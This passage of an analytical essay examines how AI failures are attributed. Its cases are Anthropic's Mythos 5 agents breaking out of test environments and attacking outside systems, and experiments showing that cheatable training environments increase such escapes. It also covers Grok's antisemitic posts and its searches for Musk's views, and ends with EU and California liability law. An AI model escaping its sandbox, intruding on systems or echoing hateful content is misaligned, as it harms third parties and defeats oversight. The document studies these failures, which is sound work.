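Anthropic asks its partners to phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains a clear rule even if the connection turns out to be open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes a false statement that the model has to interpret. The resampling results suggest that wording alone will not be enough, since a reminder lost much of its effect within three turns. They do not show how well a limit works when it is in the prompt from the first turn, before the model has committed to a plan.

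UK AISI chose much the same changes to the environment. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how the institute designs its tests. The institute cannot retrain Mythos 5, so it is limited to remedies like these.

The most direct evidence about the work on the model comes from a choice Anthropic made before the release. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them with early forms of the tasks that teach boundaries. Anthropic released the version trained without these tasks. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable.

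The company later retrained Mythos 5 from a point midway through its original training, using a wider range of such tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the midway model averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the newly trained version about 2.8. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. The test used only 12 simulated scenarios, but it compares models with a common starting point, so it is much better evidence about training than a comparison between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

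The case for repairing flawed training tasks is less direct. Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems to a greater degree than before the extra training. Flawed tasks can therefore produce this sort of behaviour, but the experiment does not show that they did so in Mythos 5, and Anthropic found no single root cause. Mild biased reasoning appeared in about 2.0% of Mythos 5's late training episodes and in 2.5% of Mythos 5.1's, although Mythos 5.1 behaves better.

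Not all these repairs followed from the revised attribution. Anthropic had already stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026, flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty and put those back only once they were fixed. In the July report, Anthropic favoured the operational explanation but still promised more training against the lengths to which Mythos 5 had gone.

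The new tests have become routine. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* lists a section of the November system card for Mythos 5.2 on the model's tendency to publish harmful content in public package registries.

### Whether counting intrusions would have been enough

Someone with the behaviour-only view could have arrived at the environmental remedies without asking what the models believed. Six of the 141,006 runs in the first search involved intrusions, or about one in 23,500. Sealing the environments takes little effort compared with retraining, and it should reduce that rate to almost zero.

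The problem is that sealing would bring the count to zero without changing the weights of Mythos 5. In the formula's terms, sealing removes a rare situation from D but leaves m, the model's rate in that situation, unchanged. Anyone who later gave the same model an open connection would bring the situation back. UK AISI had already given it one, and about one run in five went wrong.

A defender of the view would answer that the deployment distribution also includes UK AISI's runs and every agent that people run on the internet. Measured across all of that, Mythos 5 would have looked dangerous whatever the explanation, and a developer could have tried new training and kept whatever lowered the rate. Anthropic made this kind of measurement when it compared the two continuations from midway through training. The answer is correct, though incomplete, and it means that counting could in principle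 have led to nearly the whole list.

A count of intrusions alone would not have identified the situations in which to count them. Before July, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. As with the fishing trips and Python strings, random sampling could easily have missed this combination. The company learned which features mattered by reading the records and then changing one feature at a time. It also learned from this work that a monitor should sometimes ignore a model's reasoning, which a count would not have suggested.

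The case also shows the harm a premature attribution can do. "Closer to an operational failure" was a claim about the source of the behaviour, and accepting it would have led to the shorter list of remedies. Anthropic avoided that outcome because it kept investigating and tested the claim by changing the evidence instead of relying on the models' explanations.

### Anthropic, Irregular and outside reviewers

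Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner and said both companies could have prevented the incidents, for example by checking internet access beforehand or reading the records sooner. It said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" and did not say how much each company was to blame, in line with the engineering custom of investigating failures without looking for culprits. Irregular began its own investigation.

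That sentence commits Anthropic to repairs but leaves open who would owe what to the organisations whose systems Claude entered. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* names Irregular as the builder of all four evaluations and quotes the cybersecurity lawyer Ilia Kolochenko's warning that a victim's complaint could oblige prosecutors to investigate. A prosecutor might care less about the model's biased reasoning than about who was supposed to check the connection.

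Under the technical findings, more parties share responsibility than in the July account. Irregular built the environments, but Anthropic wrote the prompts that lacked limits, trained the models and, in the Opus 4.6 case, ran the harness whose exit command failed. In the British incident, the institute chose to open the connection. According to The Record, the institute accepted that its "evaluation design choices" had enabled the incident "to some degree", but also described the agent's behaviour as more severe than it had expected.

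Nearly all the evidence about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them. The company has published the Mythos 5 record so that others can analyse it, and has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agreement gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Its initial term was eight weeks, which both sides can extend.

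METR does not appear to have published findings on the four incidents by early December 2026. Its October review of Anthropic's August Risk Report is easily mistaken for such findings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on that report, under an earlier arrangement with less access, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication but made no redactions. UK AISI is also giving METR the records of its own incident, so METR may eventually be able to compare how Mythos 5 behaved when the connection was open by mistake and when it was open by design.

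## Grok's extremist posts: attribution as a public defence

Anthropic published the experiments that undermined its first explanation. A year earlier, Elon Musk's AI company xAI had also blamed a public failure on the software around its model, but it stuck to that explanation and released little that outsiders could use to check it.

### Sixteen hours on X

xAI's chatbot Grok answers users publicly on the social network X, which xAI also owned. On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that the company had improved Grok "significantly". On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave instructions for breaking into a user's house, according to Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025). The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which members of both houses of Congress signed, adds that Grok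 repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

xAI paused the bot that day and published its explanation late on Friday 11 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code "upstream" of the bot had brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI stressed that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok", as TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports. In August, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple". Jewish Insider quotes her as saying that it involved no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning.

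Musk's own explanation had changed that week. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* quotes him as saying first that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and later that the cause was "a system prompt regression".

### How three lines could produce such posts

xAI says it found the harmful instructions through ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. It blamed three lines. The first told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The last told it to reply like a human, be engaging and not repeat information from the original post.

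When somebody mentions Grok in a thread, the model receives its instructions and posts from that thread. If those posts are hateful, matching their tone means writing something hateful. The ban on repetition may make this worse, because the model has to add something of its own. Grok's reply then joins the thread, so the next request includes Grok's earlier hateful answer. Zvi describes this loop in *No, Grok, No*, where a model that has produced such statements goes on to predict what else their author would say. The mechanism is plausible, because Gemini also misbehaved when Liu and colleagues told it to continue in the style of bad advice.

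But echoing cannot explain every post. TechCrunch reports that the historian Angus Johnston called xAI's account "easily falsified". In one of the most widely shared examples, Grok introduced the antisemitism itself and kept going while several users objected. The line about not being afraid to offend might explain that thread. Zvi warns that messages to Grok can include invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything the model received.

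xAI had also changed Grok's main system prompt in the days before the worst posts. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the new version told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views if it could substantiate them. In Zvi's chronology, Grok's claims about Jewish executives in Hollywood came before its praise of Hitler. Any such claims made before 11 p.m. on 7 July need a different explanation, because the old instructions were not yet active.

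### Two other explanations from xAI

In May 2025, Grok started making false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans in replies on unrelated subjects. According to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, xAI said that an employee had evaded its code review to make an unauthorised change. DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, notes that this was xAI's second "lone wolf" explanation. In February, it had blamed an engineer for telling Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

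The May instruction may have asked for the false claims directly. Grok wrote in replies to users that its prompt required it to accept "white genocide" in South Africa as real and to mention it even when irrelevant. Chatbots' descriptions of their own prompts are unreliable, and xAI did not disclose the wording. But if Grok's description is accurate, the model was following its instructions. None of the three July lines mentions Jews or Hitler. The model must have taken that content from the threads, from search results or from its training, so the July posts are better evidence about the model than the May ones.

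Grok 4, which xAI launched the day after the July posts, had a fault that no instruction explained. When users asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Its system prompt did not mention Musk's opinions and called for sources representing all sides.

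According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), when users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to match its answer to the company's views. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis", with a note that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". As with OpenAI's goblins, the instruction compensated for a tendency in the model. Because xAI was willing to blame the model here, its account blaming instructions for the earlier posts is somewhat more credible.

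The earlier failure also affected Grok 4. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. Deleting the old instructions could not prevent this, because the meme now reached the model through search results. xAI responded by adding another instruction, which told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

### Why people name the update

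A fire needs both a lit match and oxygen, but people usually call only the match its cause. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) explains that people consider oxygen too normal to mention. Philosophers use the term "causal selection" for singling out one of several necessary factors as the cause.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that people pick out as the cause whatever is abnormal in the circumstances, or a deliberate human act, and treat everything else as background conditions. If a factory keeps oxygen out of a process, but some leaks in and a fire starts, people call the oxygen the cause. The choice also depends on who is asking. In one of their examples, a man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips, because he is well on days when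 he doesn't eat them. His doctor blames the ulcer, because other people eat parsnips without trouble.

People are also more likely to call an action a cause when it breaks a rule. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) discusses an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser in which a department lets its administrative assistants take pens from the receptionist but tells professors to buy their own. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, leaving the receptionist with none to write down an important message. Participants were more inclined to say the professor caused the problem, although it would not have happened if either had not taken a pen. Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe later argued that such judgements help people decide where to intervene, because it usually makes more sense to correct what is abnormal than to change what is normal.

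The July update had most of the features that make people call something a cause. *MoCa* (2023) lists abnormal events, malfunctioning machines, and actions rather than omissions. The update was recent and unintended, and somebody at xAI made it. The model presumably already tended to follow such instructions, and the lack of a test that would have caught the posts was an omission. People would therefore tend to name the update as the cause even if the posts depended just as much on the model.

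People typically prefer to name the abnormal cause when the outcome needs both factors. When either would be enough, they tend to name the normal one, according to research that *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) cites. Calling the update "the cause" therefore doesn't rule out a fault in the model.

People can also disagree about what is normal. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) describes a study in which people's moral views on abortion affected what they judged to have caused a miscarriage. To xAI, neutral answers were normal for Grok and the update was the exception. In the letter from both houses, lawmakers described a "pattern of antisemitism" and asked about training data and testing. House members asked why a reasonable observer should not attribute the posts to the training data and weights instead.

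### What "independent of the model" can mean

xAI's claim could mean that the weights did not change on 7 July. There is some evidence for this. Lim said that other services using the same model were unaffected, and Zvi had noticed at the time that only the public bot seemed to misbehave, not the private version of Grok. A fault in the public bot's instructions would produce that pattern. But the two versions may have differed in other ways, and a public post is more likely to attract attention than a private chat.

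Several observers suspected new weights or new training. Read argues in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* that a prompt is generally not enough to change a chatbot's personality so completely, and thinks modified training data probably played a part. Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* reports that the computer scientist Talia Ringer suspected an early launch of Grok 4. These are informed guesses, and xAI could refute them by letting an independent auditor compare the weights from before and after the update.

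The claim could also mean that the model had nothing to do with the posts, but unchanged weights would not show that. Musk's remark that Grok was "too eager to please" describes a tendency that may well have been in the weights already. As in Hart and Honoré's parsnips example, the cause depends on the question. The old instructions may fully explain why Grok praised Hitler on 8 July and not a week earlier. But the model would have to be part of any explanation of why Grok did so when another chatbot with the same instructions might not have.

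### A test with other models

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Grok writes one extremist reply in 10,000 without the old instructions and 200 in 10,000 with them. The weights are the same in both conditions, so the instructions account for all 199 additional replies. Grok's own logs can't show whether other models would respond the same way, so suppose researchers also give another company's model the same instructions and threads. If its count rises from 1 to 190, the instructions are dangerous for models generally. If it rises only from 1 to 2, Grok is unusually susceptible to such instructions, and the next careless one could cause something similar.

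When Anthropic replayed its security tests in 2026, it gave several models the same record. xAI described experiments on Grok's instructions but none with other models. Outsiders who wanted to make that comparison would need the full instructions and everything else Grok received, including any search results and hidden text.

Nobody appears to have published such a test. Zvi was "very confident" that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would not have reacted this way, but he did not test it. His prediction was also about a different line, the one on politically incorrect claims in the published prompt, because xAI had not yet named the three lines it blamed.

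The nearest evidence comes from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 conversations with six models between August and October 2025. Testers asked survey and open-ended questions, held longer conversations, and had the models summarise documents and interpret images. The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* (2026) gives the overall scores out of 100:

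| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude | 80 |
| ChatGPT | 57 |
| DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | 49 |
| Llama | 31 |
| Grok | 21 |

xAI had deleted the old instructions by then, so they cannot explain Grok's last place. The result fits a standing weakness in Grok, but the test measured how well models recognise and counter hateful material, not how readily they echo it when told to match a thread's tone. The scores also don't show how much of the weakness was in the weights and how much in Grok's remaining instructions.

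Grok was also not necessarily the most easily influenced model. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the later Grok 4.1 was less susceptible to bad examples than Gemini but more susceptible than three other models.

### A fast repair and a narrow one

xAI's first steps required no theory of the cause. It deleted posts, paused the bot and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. Someone with the behaviour-only view could add that a test of the whole bot on real threads would probably have exposed a fault this frequent before the update reached users.

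Finding the three lines let xAI remove them and bring Grok back within days, without retraining. xAI also published the new system prompt and promised more tests before each release. Published prompts help outsiders only if they are complete. xAI had promised in May to publish its prompts, but observers who read them in July focused on the line about politically incorrect claims, which was not among the three xAI later blamed.

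The May attribution had also led to a narrow remedy. xAI promised constant monitoring and checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without permission. In July, xAI said the harmful instructions came from a code update with unintended effects. Checks on unauthorised edits would not necessarily catch such an update, and the instructions stayed active for 16 hours despite the monitoring.

The attribution also mattered to other customers, since a fault in the weights could have reached them. Musk was about to put Grok into Tesla cars, and days after the posts the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. xAI therefore had a commercial reason to clear the model. Its explanation may still be true, but the motive makes independent evidence more valuable. Jewish Insider reports that a group of House Democrats, still concerned about the contract, asked whether Musk could alter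 the government version's answers by himself, a danger that exists even if the weights are sound.

In the shop example, tracing a fault to the weights or the prompt could move responsibility between two companies. But xAI had trained the model, written its instructions and run the bot on its own network, so it would have to answer for the posts either way. At most, xAI could use its explanations to direct blame towards a rogue employee, manipulative users or forgotten code.

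xAI's statements may still have worked as a defence, because people do not always distinguish cause from responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) discusses experiments in which two people together bring about an outcome, and participants seem to take "cause" to mean "morally or institutionally responsible". A reader who does the same could take "independent of the underlying language model" to mean that xAI was less to blame.

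Representative Tom Suozzi, who had helped lead the House letter, thanked xAI for a thorough response and warned AI companies to guard against bigoted output. But when a group of Senate Democrats later questioned the Pentagon's use of Grok, they cited its antisemitic posts as part of its "track record", despite what xAI had said about the model.

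## Developer or operator: how European Union law assigns responsibility

xAI controlled every part of Grok. When a product runs on a rented model, however, one company controls the weights and another writes the prompt, so the law has to decide which of them answers for what. In the European Union, two laws from 2024 do most of this. The AI Act sets the duties of companies that make or use AI. The Product Liability Directive determines who must compensate a person whom a defective product has harmed.

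### Providers and deployers

The AI Act's two main roles are provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name (definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*). A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal purposes (SpringLex, *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*).

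The roles of provider and deployer don't match developer and operator exactly. A developer that sells access to its model is the provider of that model. An operator that builds a chatbot on the model and offers the chatbot under its own name is the provider of that system. A shop that buys a finished support assistant from such an operator is only a deployer. With ChatGPT, OpenAI is the provider of both the model and the system.

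The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. These include AI in certain products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed purposes in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. An ordinary shopping assistant is not high-risk. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that it meets requirements such as those on accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

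The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them days before many were due to start (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. The duties of model providers already apply, and full enforcement starts in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the date for the new liability rules.

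| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| AI Act: general-purpose models | since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems for listed purposes | from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| AI Act: high-risk systems in regulated products | from 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Product Liability Directive | to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

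### How a customer can become a provider

Article 25 of the AI Act covers companies that change somebody else's system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the official text with the July amendments, lists three ways in which such a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
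- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system but must help the new provider. Since July, the text has explicitly required this help to include technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. An original provider can avoid this duty by clearly ruling out high-risk uses in advance.

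Under the AI Act, a substantial modification is a change that the first conformity assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*). Even the original provider needs a new assessment if it makes such a change. Providers therefore have a reason to write the first assessment broadly, so that it covers more of their later changes.

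One of Schnurr's examples is a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to judge employees for promotion, feeds in their attendance records and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. It is less clear whether the retailer has done so if it only extends the tool to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications or adjusts the scoring through the vendor's own settings page. It is also unclear whether a substantial modification occurs if the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidance on these questions.

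A company can change a system's purpose without changing the model. If it gives a general-purpose chatbot a prompt for ranking CVs, it becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. If it instead gives the chatbot to all its staff, and some people in the personnel department start using it to summarise and compare CVs, nobody has decided to build a recruitment system. Schnurr finds it unclear whether the company has become a provider in this situation. The case is harder still if an agent starts such work without being told to, because Article 25 assumes that somebody chose the purpose.

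The rules also fit badly with interactions between AI systems. Suppose a hospital uses one system to score how risky surgery is for each patient, and another to raise an alarm when a patient gets worse, with a threshold that depends on the score. The scoring system's provider releases an update that makes the scores more accurate, as planned in its assessment. This is probably not a substantial modification. Yet the alarm system now receives scores unlike those its maker tested it on, so it may miss more emergencies even though nobody has changed it.

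### One third of the original computing power

Separate rules apply to a company that modifies a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The Commission's rough criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

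A common estimate of training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens would take

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations,

so the threshold for modifying it is 2 × 10²⁴. Now suppose an operator fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens. That takes 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, about a millionth of the threshold.

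Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples was enough to cause emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, so computing power is a poor guide to how much a modification changes behaviour. The computing-power criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle treat a small but dangerous modification as significant. However, it says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

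If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much computing power the original model took, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. For the ordinary model in the example, this fallback is 3.3 × 10²², sixty times lower than the true threshold. A modifier can therefore become a provider with a smaller modification if the developer hasn't disclosed the figures. The new provider usually has to document only its own modification, but if the original model carries systemic risk, it takes on the safety duties as well.

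These guidelines come closer than the other rules to separating model from context. A new system prompt takes no training, so it cannot meet the criterion however much it changes the model's answers. But the Commission treats everything a developer makes from one large pre-training run as the same model, even if the weights differ, so the flattering update to GPT-4o would presumably count as the same model. When an operator fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, control of the weights is an important factor in deciding who modified it.

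The guidelines do not bind the courts, and they concern only the AI Act. They have no bearing on who pays compensation.

### Compensation for a defective chatbot

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), injured people have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Software is a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A company that sells somebody else's product under its own name also counts as the manufacturer.

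Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. A customer whose only loss is money, because an assistant wrongly promised a refund, must use other law, such as contract. The organisations whose systems Claude entered during Anthropic's tests with Irregular could not have claimed under the directive either.

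A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They cannot use this defence when the defect is due to software, including updates, that is still within their control. A manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises changes to the software, or if it can supply updates. Nearly every hosted chatbot would remain within its operator's control under that definition.

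A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer. This could apply to a firm that downloads a model's weights, fine-tunes them and sells the result. The firm can escape liability by proving that the damage relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This is hard to prove after fine-tuning, because training a model on legal questions, for example, may also change its medical answers.

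Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, although member states may remove it. For a product that stays within the manufacturer's control, the relevant knowledge includes what researchers learn after release. A company that fine-tuned a model in early 2025 could have argued that the standard tests showed no hidden misalignment. The experiments with fishing trips and Python strings have since weakened that argument.

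Courts must presume that a product is defective if the company fails to hand over relevant evidence when it should, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it malfunctions in an obvious way. In technically complex cases, courts must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the injured person shows that it is likely but would have excessive difficulty proving it. According to the directive's introduction, claimants need not explain an AI system's inner workings to show this difficulty. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

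If two companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. The one that pays can then try to recover some of it from the other under national law.

### A fitness chatbot after a model update

Suppose an operator launches a fitness chatbot for healthy adults in January 2027, using a model it rents from a developer. Some months later, the chatbot begins telling people to go without water before a weigh-in, and a user suffers kidney damage.

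Whatever caused the change, the directive does not settle whether the chatbot's advice counts as information or as the behaviour of software, so a court would have to decide. The directive does not treat information as a product, and so does not cover bad advice in an e-book. The advice seems more likely to count as software behaviour, because a manufacturer should remain liable, according to the directive's introduction, for harmful behaviour if it designed a product able to behave unexpectedly.

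In case (a), the developer had replaced the weights. The user can claim from the operator, because the chatbot is the operator's product and the model is a component of it. The user can also claim from the developer if the new model was defective and made the chatbot defective. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect is attributable to the chatbot's design or to the operator's instructions. This will be difficult to prove if the same prompt was harmless with the old weights.

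An operator that had asked for a fixed version of the model might argue that it never agreed to the change. This argument probably would not defeat the user's claim, because the operator could still update its own chatbot and so kept control of it. The argument might, however, help the operator recover what it paid the user from the developer.

Under the AI Act, the developer is still the provider of the same model and must keep its documentation up to date. If the model carries systemic risk, the developer must also reassess it and report serious incidents. The operator needs no new conformity assessment, because a general fitness chatbot is not normally high-risk. If the chatbot were a high-risk medical device, Schnurr's open question about replacing the underlying model would apply to the operator.

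### The same chatbot after a new prompt

In case (b), the weights stayed the same, but the operator added an instruction to give firm plans and never refer anyone to a doctor. The operator is the obvious company to sue because it changed its own product. This change does not make it the provider of the model, and it was already the provider of the system. A gym that bought a finished high-risk system and rewrote the prompt might become the system's provider under Article 25. Schnurr lists revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that can alter a system's risk.

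The developer has a better defence here than after its own update, because it can point to the operator's instruction. The user could reply that a safe model would have warned about dehydration despite that instruction. Running the same prompt on other companies' models would help show what safety the public can expect. If nearly all of them gave the warning, the rented model would look defective too.

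The law is least clear if the harm came from an interaction between the model and the prompt, and would not have happened with a different model or a different prompt. The directive does not specify whether a defect is "attributable" to the chatbot's design when the design was only one of two necessary causes. If a defective component makes a product defective, the manufacturers of both are liable, but this rule does not settle whether a model that goes wrong only with a bad prompt is defective.

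### The same chatbot with new users

In case (c), neither company changed anything. The chatbot had always given this advice to the few people who asked about cutting weight quickly. Then the chatbot became popular with teenage wrestlers, who ask about it often.

If the operator advertised to teenagers, the user has a strong claim. Courts must consider the specific needs of the group for whom a product is intended, so the same software can be safe enough for adults but defective for teenagers. If the operator did not seek teenage users, the claim depends on whether it could reasonably have foreseen them, and the directive's introduction mentions the foreseeable behaviour of children. An "adults only" clause in the terms of service would not be enough, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

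The operator might still argue that the chatbot was safe for its users at launch and became defective only when different people started using it. The law removes that defence if the defect is due to software within the operator's control or to a lack of updates needed to maintain safety. Neither exception clearly applies when the software has stayed the same and the users have changed. A court could say that the operator should have updated the chatbot once it saw who was using it. But according to the directive's introduction, the directive does not impose an obligation to provide updates.

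The developer is less directly connected to the harm, but it sold a general-purpose model that it could expect teenagers to use. The developer would probably argue that choosing the audience and adding protections were part of the operator's design.

Under the AI Act, a larger or younger audience does not by itself make a system high-risk. Schnurr treats a wider group of users within the same purpose as an unclear case even for systems that are already high-risk. But if a clinic used a general-purpose chatbot to plan patients' treatment, the chatbot could become a medical device, and the clinic the provider of a high-risk system, without any change to the software.

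### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) deals with a narrower problem. If someone who developed, modified or used an AI system is sued over harm that it allegedly caused, they may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee said it knew of nobody who had succeeded with such a defence, but it described an attempt in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after booking his flight. The airline refused to pay and called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the passenger $812.02. The law firm Baker Botts thinks that AB 316 only makes explicit what courts were likely to conclude anyway.

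Business groups feared that the bill would also exclude evidence about what caused the harm. The final text expressly allows evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others. If the fitness chatbot had injured a Californian, the operator could therefore still blame the developer's update and the developer could still blame the prompt, but neither could blame the chatbot itself.

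Injured people have more to prove under AB 316 than under the European directive. AB 316 creates no new liability and no presumption of a defect, so they still have to prove every part of their case. It may also be difficult to apply to surprising behaviour, because a company may argue that nobody could have foreseen what its model did, which is close to arguing that the model did it by itself.

### Control of the change

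An injured person in Europe mostly does not need to know whether the fault was in the model or the context. The test for a defect covers the safety of the whole product, as someone with the behaviour-only view would want. The operator is responsible for the whole chatbot, including the parts it rents. Control matters most at this stage, and in case (c) that means control of the product, since nobody had made a change.

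The line between model and context often matches who controls what, because developers usually hold the weights and operators usually write the prompt. But a company that runs downloaded weights controls both. And when faults in the serving stack made Claude worse in August 2025, an operator renting Claude could not have fixed them. If operators were responsible for everything outside the weights, that operator would wrongly have been held responsible for those faults.

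When two companies each controlled part of the system and must settle who finally pays, they need to establish technically which part caused the defect. The developer's defence depends on whether the defect came from its model or from the chatbot's design. Replaying conversations with the old and new weights and prompts would provide the best evidence.

The operator usually cannot run that experiment, because only the developer has the old weights. The directive's rules on disclosing evidence cover requests between the injured person and the company being sued, while national law governs requests to third parties. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the duty to help a new provider applies only to high-risk systems. An operator of an ordinary chatbot would therefore be wise to record which prompt and model version produced each answer, and to have the developer agree by contract to keep old versions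 available for testing.
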